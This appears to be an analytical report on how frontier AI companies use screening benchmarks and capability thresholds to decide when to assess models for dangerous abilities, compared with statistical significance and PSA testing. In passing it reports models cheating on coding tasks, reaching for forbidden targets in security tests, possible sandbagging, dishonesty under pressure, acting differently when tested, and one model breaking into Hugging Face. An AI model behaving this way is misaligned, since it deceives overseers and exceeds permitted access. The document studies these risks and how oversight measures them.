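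OpenAI's leaders have meanwhile proposed another cheap measure as the basis for industry-wide limits. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed a set level of capability. They would define the levels by perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

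perplexity = exp(average loss per token).

A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers can measure it throughout training with little extra computation, and it tracks general ability more directly than the amount of compute does. But it depends on the test text and on how a model divides that text into tokens. Pachocki concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare, and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

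The proposal would use perplexity to decide when a company must provide proof of its safeguards, which is a suitable role for a screening test. It is still only a proposal, and it does not specify who would enforce the limits.

### Microsoft's general-ability benchmarks

Microsoft makes the deeper assessment compulsory after a positive, which OpenAI doesn't. Its screen, the "leading indicator assessment", doesn't ask about weapons at all. It uses benchmarks of abilities that Microsoft considers precursors to dangerous ones:

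- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and the use of tools
- advanced software engineering.

Microsoft screens its models during and after pre-training, after post-training and before release. After that, it repeats the screen at least every six months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Heron's company stopped testing after one screen. A schedule like Microsoft's would have required another test within six months, though that would still have been four months after Heron's users found their improvement.

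The screen applies to any model that the European, Californian or New York rules on frontier models cover. It also applies when Microsoft fine-tunes a model, its own or another company's, using more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know how much compute that was, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold for fine-tuning at about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Under Microsoft's policy, a model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" must go on to the deeper assessment. Evaluators try to bring out the model's full ability with fine-tuning, better prompts and tools, and they record any doubts about their own methods. They also consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with other tools. They then rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each kind of danger. Microsoft may release models rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards,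 while models rated high or critical need further review and stronger protection.

To retire tests that have become too easy, Microsoft also requires the benchmarks in its screen to have low saturation, which it defines as the best models typically scoring below 70%. This figure is used to choose benchmarks, and a model doesn't pass the screen just by scoring under 70%. Most public biology benchmarks would have failed this requirement by mid-2025, because leading models were already scoring near the maximum.

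Each time Microsoft changes a benchmark, it has to decide again which scores count as frontier performance. If it retires a benchmark on which a new model would have scored 85% and substitutes one on which the model scores 40%, evaluators can conclude little from the 40% until they have run older models on the new benchmark too. Microsoft's description of the screen gives no cut-off, so the phrase "frontier capabilities" leaves its staff as much discretion as the word "may" leaves OpenAI's.

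Microsoft also requires enough questions to allow for randomness in a model's answers. With 100 questions and an average score of 65%, this randomness can move the score up or down by as much as 9 points, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 questions, it can move the score by at most 3 points. So a developer with a small benchmark could clear a model on one run and flag it on the next.

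General benchmarks work best for models whose dangerous abilities grow along with their other abilities. They could easily miss Heron, a model trained mostly on viral genomes, because it might be mediocre at software engineering and spatial reasoning. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early signs for now, and intends to move towards direct tests of dangerous capabilities as those tests improve.

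A model that screens negative skips the deeper assessment for now, but it remains under Microsoft's ordinary AI rules. Every model that has to take the screen also gets baseline security protection, whatever it scores. This avoids one way a screening result can become a final verdict, in which a model below the cut-off gets no protection at all.

### xAI's lying test

In August 2025 xAI stated two "risk acceptance criteria" for releasing a system. To limit help with weapons, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. To limit the risk of people losing control of an AI system, it had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark.

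MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) tests whether a model will contradict what it appears to believe. An evaluator asks the model a question neutrally, asks again in a situation that pressures it to lie, and compares the answers. In an invented example, a model first states correctly that a company's product failed a safety test, then denies it when told to act as the company's press officer. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is mistaken but not dishonest. Comparing the answers separates honesty from knowledge, which matters because larger models can know more without being more honest.

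Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, criticized the criterion in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). He argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model, and that pre-release benchmark scores are a poor way to manage that risk anyway.

The cut-off is lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the test's situations would meet it. But his objection also applies to a much stricter cut-off, because meeting one would still be weak evidence about whether a model would sabotage its developer's work or evade monitoring. A model could play a deceitful press officer whenever a user asked and never deceive its developer. Another could refuse every such role but conceal its behaviour in the one case where concealment mattered, and this second model would rank as safer on MASK. A low dishonesty rate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient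 for safety.

xAI acknowledged part of the problem in the same document, writing that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises that it is in a test. It also had other evidence. It reported that its models didn't show high levels of worrying tendencies in real use, and it pointed to the public scrutiny of its model Grok on the social network X. But MASK supplied the only number that a model had to meet for this risk. xAI planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks.

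The rule for restricted questions is more closely related to the danger it addresses, but it measures how the model behaves with its safeguards, not what it could do without them. If the model answered just under 1 in 20 restricted questions, someone who sent 100 typical ones could expect nearly five answers. The potential harm would depend on which questions were answered, since a single missing step may matter more than general background. xAI also ran several capability benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, but set no cut-off for any of them.

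xAI let a test result decide its cybersecurity safeguards. It reported that independent testers had found its models less capable than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks, so it relied only on its basic policy of refusing clearly criminal requests. It promised to reassess the risk with future releases.

xAI (2025) kept both criteria and the cyber finding in the version of 30 December, which it had adapted to comply with California's new law. Neither criterion survives in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. By then the company described frontier models, when combined with suitable software, as able to give meaningful help with cyberattacks, and it listed training, filters and monitoring as protections. Less than a year separates that assessment from the one that had justified relying on refusals.

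The June policy sets no numerical cut-offs. xAI will conduct a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and smaller evaluations after events such as a model update or a serious incident. Before a release, it must weigh the evidence as a whole, including how reliable the tests were, and find the risks acceptable. If it can't, it may add safeguards, restrict the model to trusted users or repeat the assessment.

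This fixes the main fault of the MASK rule, because no single score can now decide the outcome. It also makes the policy harder to check. Anyone with access to the test could have caught xAI releasing a model with a dishonesty rate of 60%, but an outsider has no comparable way to show that an overall judgement was wrong. xAI says it reviews the "risk tiers" for each category of risk, but the document doesn't define any tiers. The same sentence appears in the governance framework OpenAI published a month earlier, where the tiers take up several pages.

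### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decided when to look again

From October 2024, Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to be comprehensively assessed. A model met this standard if automated tests in risky areas showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more operations. Six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and elicitation also met the standard. If neither applied, the policy required no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order it.

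Comparing each new model with the last fully assessed one kept small gains from adding up unnoticed. Suppose each new model was equivalent to a 1.4-fold increase in effective compute over the one before. No model would reach the factor of four if compared only with its immediate predecessor. Compared with the last fully assessed model, the fourth successor would stand at 1.4⁴ ≈ 3.8 and the fifth at 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4, so the fifth would get a comprehensive assessment. The rule still relied on the earlier verdict, so if experts had wrongly cleared that model, its slightly improved successors would pass without anyone revisiting the mistake.

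Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, which is built around Risk Reports, which assess the risks from its models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for improving safeguards. The main question is now whether the company can justify the risks it is taking, rather than whether a new model has improved enough to need testing. A screening score can still be evidence in a Risk Report, but it no longer formally exempts a model from assessment.

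Google DeepMind addresses the same problem through where it sets the cut-off for its early-warning tests. Its framework describes "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without additional protection. A model is supposed to reach an alert threshold before it reaches such a level, early enough that it won't get there before the next round of tests. In the framework's first version, from 2024, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

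The gap between the alert level and the critical level therefore has to cover any capability a model could gain between tests. Allowing for users' tools brought Heron's cut-off down to 61%. If scores also rose by 2 points a month and the company tested every three months, it would have to lower the cut-off by another 6 points, to 55%. A developer that tested less often would need an even lower cut-off. When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response, so an alert doesn't count as a finding of danger.

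### What a review of twelve policies found

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%. The scores cover what companies had written by 2025, and companies may do more or less than that.

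Two of the most common gaps were that the companies generally didn't set quantitative risk tolerances, meaning how much harm they would accept and at what probability, and didn't specify the capability level at which they would pause development. OpenAI comes closer than most to specifying that level, since its policy requires a halt at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Microsoft promises to pause if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, but doesn't say what capability level would indicate such a risk.

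A company that hasn't decided how large a chance of harm it will accept has no principled way to choose an indicative threshold for its screening tests, and outsiders can't judge whether the threshold it chose is too high.

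## What happened when models came close to the thresholds?

Anthropic based its first safety policy, in 2023, on "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. From 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI kept producing models and couldn't tell whether these had crossed such a threshold. They usually added safeguards anyway, but handled the open question differently from case to case. OpenAI later settled the question for its model Astra. Anthropic left it open for Claude Opus 4, and answered it for Claude Opus 4.6 mainly by asking its own staff.

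### The precautionary designations of 2025

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers ten kinds of test. They include the trial in which people drafted plans to acquire a biological weapon, red-teaming by experts, and tests of virology, laboratory work and evading DNA sellers' security checks.

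In the planning trial, Opus 4's uplift ratio was 2.5, half the fivefold improvement that Anthropic treated as its sign of significant extra risk. On that number alone, the model would have passed. But Anthropic concluded from all the evidence that it couldn't rule the capability out, and it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of safeguards that includes classifiers to block dangerous requests and better protection of the model's weights. Under the policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for the decision.

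Screening tests were only one part of this inquiry, but it ended without a verdict on the capability, and the precaution has since become permanent. Fourteen months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still committed the company to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against this danger. Because the safeguards were in place either way, Anthropic had little practical reason to find out whether Opus 4 had needed them.

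OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse websites and operate software for its user. The company treated it as High in biology and activated the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had set out plans in June 2025 for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and tighter security, because its models were approaching the High threshold.

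A precautionary designation is much less disruptive than shelving a model. If Opus 4 was harmless, its users lost only some legitimate answers about biology. That makes a false positive tolerable and helps explain why both companies could act on weak evidence.

OpenAI later applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity, before it had a result to interpret. It announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High, the level at which a model could, for example, develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. A company that presumes every new model is at High can't wrongly rate one below that level, but outsiders then learn little about a particular model from the label.

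### Claude Opus 4.6 and the tests that stopped working

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, though its tests could no longer support that conclusion. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

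On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic had used automated tests to rule out a model's ability to replace a researcher. In one test, the model had to make a program run faster. Anthropic set the cutoff at a 100-fold speedup and associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold. The test could therefore no longer rule the ability out, but the result didn't prove that Opus 4.6 had it, since a researcher's job also includes choosing problems and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong.

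Anthropic therefore needed other evidence and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on staff impressions of the model. The staff knew the work better than any outsider, but they also worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the formal tests no longer revealed much and that Anthropic was relying on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". He agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3, and thought every other company's system was worse. But he objected to the process, which he didn't expect to reliably give the right answer for the next major model, Opus 5.

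He also doubted that outsiders could have caught a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6, which he thought allowed only limited automated testing.

Anthropic checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming, or "sandbagging". It randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, had another Claude model grade them for signs of refusal or deliberate error, and had a researcher review the suspicious ones. The researcher found no explicit sandbagging, but Anthropic conceded that such a check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentioned in its written reasoning.

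In the spring, METR (2026) published another outside review, which examined what Anthropic had written about automated research in its February Risk Report. METR produced an original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers also saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. This let them check Anthropic's reasoning in detail, but they published about three months after the company announced its verdict on Opus 4.6.

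The high scores should have led to a fuller inquiry, such as a trial in which Opus 4.6 attempted a junior researcher's actual assignments over several weeks. Anthropic used the survey instead to judge capability, but it did more to assess risk than its negative verdict required. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced the verdict. A wrong verdict would therefore have done less damage, because Anthropic had already done much of the work that a positive verdict would have triggered.

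### How Astra went from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 is the clearest example of a screen leading to a fuller assessment. The question was whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels, in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention.
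- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI hadn't yet classified the model.

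**Restrictions during the inquiry.** OpenAI restricted Astra before it had a final answer. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, having previously required monitoring only for training and evaluation. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

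On 18 August, a significant number of tasks were still waiting to move to more secure computers. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after another of its models broke into Hugging Face. Both events contributed to the slowdown, so the screening result accounts for only part of the delay. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's abilities exceed what the benchmark can measure. OpenAI also worried that the test was contaminated.

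OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. These flaws had become public more recently, so contamination was less likely. Astra ran code of its choice on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far less text to do it. It also discovered two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. The test was small, with each problem worth five percentage points, but the two new flaws provided evidence that a score could not, because the benchmark asked only for attacks on known flaws and the Critical threshold concerns unknown ones.

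Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it combined the flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox, the sealed-off area where web pages run, and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to complete control. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

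This evidence is much stronger than a benchmark score because the systems were real and the flaws were new, but it doesn't cover the whole definition. The first condition refers to many systems, but OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system, along with the V8 flaws. The condition also excludes human intervention, but experts led the assessment and OpenAI didn't specify how much they helped. OpenAI reached its conclusion from all the evidence together, which required some judgement about how far the examples generalise. If that judgement is wrong, OpenAI has restricted a model slightly too early.

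OpenAI made the decision itself. In August it had promised that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test Astra's abilities, but its September announcement included no findings from them.

**Release after a positive verdict.** The designation didn't settle whether OpenAI could release Astra. That depended on safeguards against two dangers, people misusing the model and the model taking unauthorised action. Against misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to get past its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker's attempts were independent and each had the remaining 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

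1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%.

Refusals alone would therefore not stop a persistent attacker, and OpenAI adds classifiers and a search for abusive accounts.

To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model that recognised the trap would also score zero.

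OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and planned a public release, but at first only a small group of testers would have access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

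A week after OpenAI's first statement on Astra, Anthropic published its second Risk Report. The report covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July, including an internal one called Model 2, which appears to be stronger than the best model Anthropic sells. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company doesn't plan to release it.

Anthropic concluded that none of its models had met the threshold for automated AI research. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, the company kept its risk rating at "low" but was less confident in it than in February because its best task-based tests had saturated.

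The company introduced a harder benchmark, CoBench, which consists of technical problems that Anthropic's own staff had solved in the past. A model has to find the cause of each. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the scores:

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level at which Anthropic thinks a model could replace its research staff | 85% |

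Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. This lowers that model's score in particular, so the table probably exaggerates Model 2's lead. The 85% figure is also Anthropic's own estimate, and diagnosing a past problem is only part of a researcher's work. CoBench can still measure changes in capability that the older tests can't, so it is a better screen than the tests it replaced.

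Besides using the benchmark, Anthropic looked at the trend in its models' general abilities and interviewed researchers. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company found that AI had significantly sped up its internal research, but didn't believe that the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The saturated tests had thus led to a broader inquiry than in February, though Anthropic's own staff carried it out. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so.

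For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic tried to estimate the risk itself. It put the chance that a given group would attempt to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that a successful group's weapon would then be used at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives, for one group,

- at the low end, 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005
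- at the high end, 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002.

With ten such groups, the chance would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range that matches the one Mowshowitz quotes. He objects that the middle number depends on how much help AI provides, which is what the company is trying to assess. The calculation makes Anthropic's assumptions visible, but it is too uncertain to determine whether a particular model is safe enough.

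The report also disclosed a failure in the safeguards that Anthropic had adopted for Opus 4. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in which the biological classifiers did not run on the conversations of roughly 50,000 contractors, because the traffic was labeled for internal use. In February, Anthropic had estimated the risk from known kinds of weapons as "very low", and it raised that estimate to "low". A precautionary designation leaves the capability question open on the assumption that the safeguards will work, so a failure like this weakens the case for leaving it open.

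### Did Anthropic correct its thresholds or avoid them?

Anthropic changed its thresholds several times as its models approached them. The wording for AI research changed as follows.

| Date | What a model, or AI progress as a whole, had to show |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Full automation of entry-level AI research, with a separate threshold for dramatically faster progress |
| February 2026 | Two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, in a single year |
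| April 2026 | The same doubling, clarified to mean progress in AI capabilities and not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | A doubling of overall progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

The July policy also counts a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It has no threshold for entry-level work.

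In the policy's example, computing and better algorithms together normally improve AI ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. Since 3 × 3 = 9, AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. But the overall pace hasn't changed, so this wouldn't cross the threshold under the July wording.

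Anthropic has a reasonable argument for this. It wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and the faster research produces still better AI. If AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the trend may continue unchanged. On this reading, the old wording was a poor screen that could have produced a false positive, and the company corrected it. Anthropic also concedes that the threshold has been hard to define in measurable terms.

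There is a precedent for turning a verdict back into a screen. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it first specified, didn't justify them. Reaching that level would instead lead to more tests and faster preparation.

Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He accepts that good evidence can justify loosening a rule. But he thinks the standard for doing so should be much higher than it is, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold, because the point of an if-then commitment was to agree on the response in advance.

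The timing gives his argument some force, because the July wording took effect a week before the cutoff date for the August report's assessment of Anthropic's models. Anthropic also describes the doubling as a possible early warning, but a warning triggered only when overall progress accelerates comes later than one that measures AI's contribution directly. In the example above, the pace could jump at once if whatever was slowing progress went away.

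Still, the July change probably didn't alter the August result. Anthropic estimated that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research even compared with working without AI, so its models would also have stayed below the threshold under the looser reading. The February change is harder to defend on those grounds. Anthropic concluded, on evidence it called subjective, that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, and two weeks later it replaced the policy containing that threshold. The company kept much of the safety work that the threshold would have required, since its Risk Reports now cover sabotage whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, but it no longer has to say publicly when AI could do a junior researcher's job.

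The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons changed too. In March 2025 it covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Since May 2026 it has covered models that can replace a scarce specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic says this better reflects the danger it is worried about. Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about the others it excludes. For instance, the threshold might not cover a model that let a team with its own specialist work ten times faster. He notes that Anthropic put very strict classifiers on biology anyway.

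The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves decisions to release models, propose such changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect. That record gives the reasons for the new wording but doesn't show how the company's existing models would have fared under the old wording. Outsiders would need that comparison to tell whether a change was a correction or an evasion.

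## Why do organisations let a screen decide?

OpenAI warns in its policy that a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, yet the policy also lets an advisory group stop at a low score. Several ordinary pressures can lead people to rely on a screen even when they know it is fallible. Company documents and outside reviews show some of these pressures in AI, while others are inferences from the incentives. Statistics, medicine and merger law have used cut-offs for much longer, so their experience offers a check on those inferences.

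### Five pressures on a company with a screen

The first pressure is cost. Because trials with novices cost so much more than benchmarks, developers typically skip further assessment of models that look weak early on. This is a proper use of a screen, but the result starts to become a final verdict when the company stops thinking of the skipped assessment as postponed. That companies take this step is an inference, but they have a clear incentive to do so, because the saving appears at once in somebody's budget, while the harm from a missed danger comes later, if at all, and falls mostly on people outside the company.

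Releases also come faster than experts can work. OpenAI gives its frequent releases as a reason for needing tests that scale, and the UK AI Security Institute had only three working days with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose a team of virologists needs three weeks to assess each model, and the company flags a new model every two weeks. Over a year, 26 models arrive, the team finishes 17, and nine are left waiting. The company can hire more virologists or delay its releases. It can also raise the cut-off until it flags only as many models as the team can assess, but then a staffing limit will look like a finding about danger. It is unknown whether any AI company has done this. OpenAI's and Microsoft's policies don't give their cut-offs, so an outsider couldn't tell.

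A number is also easier to defend than a judgement. If something goes wrong, the manager who released the invented model Heron at 64% can point to the 70% cut-off. A manager who held Heron back because a virologist felt uneasy would have to defend that unease to colleagues who wanted to release it. Anthropic showed the same preference when it regretted having to judge Opus 4.6 subjectively. Critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz faulted it for judging subjectively, which added to the pressure to rely on numbers.

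The idea that this preference leads companies to follow a score against their experts' advice is only an inference, and one prominent case is evidence against it. Claude Opus 4's uplift ratio was half the level Anthropic had taken as a sign of significant extra risk, but the company still added the stronger safeguards.

Caveats also disappear when results pass from one document to the next, even if nobody lies. Heron's evaluators might write that it scored 64% without search tools, on a benchmark that covers only part of laboratory work. A summary for executives might shorten this to "below the threshold", and the release file to "no dangerous biological capability". Anthropic's report on Claude 4 is partial evidence that this happens in AI, because it left out an earlier warning about a biology test that had become too easy. Caveats lost between a technical report and an internal summary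 are harder to observe, because companies seldom publish the summaries.

The last pressure comes from people working to improve the score itself. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, but the same thing can happen with any measure. A test score stops tracking ability once developers start changing the other things that affect it.

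Random error is one of those things. Suppose Heron's true average on the 300-question benchmark is 72%, slightly above the cut-off. By chance alone, a model of that ability will score below 70% about one time in five. If the company trains five equally capable versions and their random errors are independent, the probability that at least one scores below 70% is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

A company that releases whichever version scored lowest has probably found a lucky version and not a safer one.

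The documented AI cases mostly involve pressure to score high, because developers and models usually gain from high scores. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's coding tasks. On a test for dangerous capabilities, however, a developer who wants to release quickly gains from a low score, and could get one by putting little effort into elicitation or by training the model to refuse the test's questions. Meta's low scores on its hacking tests show how much weak elicitation can hide, but not that anybody intended it. The idea that developers deliberately seek low scores therefore remains an inference.

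### The significance level in statistics

Scientists have used a cut-off of this kind for about a century. When researchers compare two groups, they often calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if some assumed model, typically one with no real effect, were true. The statistician Ronald Fisher popularised 0.05 as a convenient cut-off in the 1920s. He treated a single result below it as a reason to look further, and regarded a fact as established only when well-designed experiments rarely failed to produce such results.

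Over the following decades, 0.05 became the point at which journals and scientists accepted a finding. A cut-off like this can survive without anyone defending it. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's first formal position on p-values, traces its own origins to two questions from George Cobb, a retired professor of statistics. Cobb asked why colleges teach 0.05, and answered that scientists and journal editors still use it. He then asked why scientists still use it, and answered that their colleges taught it to them.

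The statement's third principle is that nobody should base a scientific conclusion, or a business or policy decision, only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. P-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are nearly the same evidence, but a 0.05 threshold counts only the first as a discovery. Wasserstein and Lazar add that a p-value near 0.05 is only weak evidence against the assumption of no effect, and that a large p-value isn't evidence for that assumption.

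The laboratory trial with 153 novices shows why the second point matters for AI. Its result was not statistically significant, so a reader who followed the rule might conclude that the models don't help, but the data were also consistent with a large benefit.

The harm to science came largely from what researchers did to get under the line. Someone who tests 20 effects that don't exist, with independent data, has a

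1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance of at least one significant result. If the researcher publishes only that one, readers see a discovery. As Wasserstein and Lazar point out, this can happen even if the researcher runs few formal tests, because it is enough to choose what to report after seeing the data. The published literature then contains too many false findings. They count the misuse of statistics as one cause, among others, of scientists' trouble in reproducing each other's results.

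The Association recommended that researchers report how many hypotheses they explored and every analysis they ran, and that they consider other measures such as confidence intervals and likelihood ratios. Ron Wasserstein, the Association's director, said in an interview for Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) that scientists should look at the size of an effect and the uncertainty around it. One psychology journal had gone further and banned p-values.

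Practice has been slow to change. Wasserstein and Lazar admitted that the statement contained nothing new and that statisticians had been giving the same warnings for decades, "to little avail". Three years later, Wasserstein (2019) wrote that the original idea of significance was "irretrievably lost" and that "the tool has become the tyrant". Evidently, even good written caveats, which AI companies also produce, can't stop people from treating a cut-off as a verdict while journals and employers still reward them for passing it.

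AI developers can't fully adopt the statisticians' remedy, though. A scientist can publish an estimate with a wide margin of error and leave the question open for other laboratories, but a company has to decide whether to release its model. Wasserstein and Lazar accept that practical work often requires a yes or a no. AI developers also face a different kind of error. The cut-off in science mainly let through false claims that something exists, which other scientists could later fail to reproduce. The more harmful mistake in AI testing is usually to conclude wrongly that a danger doesn't exist, and users may be the first to discover it.

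### The PSA test in medicine

Positive results on a blood test for prostate cancer came to be treated as verdicts. The test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate produces. A high level can indicate cancer, but also an infection or a harmless enlargement of the prostate. Doctors commonly followed a high result with a biopsy, and if the biopsy found cancer, they often went on to surgery or radiotherapy. Many prostate cancers grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the patient. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and treating it can leave a man impotent or incontinent.

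The best evidence on the test's benefits and harms comes from a trial that began in 1993 in eight European countries. Researchers randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 to two groups and invited only one group to repeated PSA tests. Roobol, de Vos and colleagues (2025) report the results after a median follow-up of 23 years in *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*.

| | Result at 23 years | 95% interval |
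|---|---|---|
| Deaths from prostate cancer in the invited group | 13% lower | 5% to 20% lower |
| Diagnoses of prostate cancer in the invited group | 30% higher | 26% to 33% higher |
| Men invited for each death prevented | 456 | 306 to 943 |
| Men diagnosed for each death prevented | 12 | 8 to 26 |

For every 10,000 men invited for testing, about 22 fewer died of the disease. The test saves lives, so abandoning it would also do harm. But more of the invited men were diagnosed, even though random assignment made the groups alike at the start and a blood test doesn't cause cancer. After so many years, many of the extra diagnoses were probably of cancers that would otherwise have stayed unnoticed.

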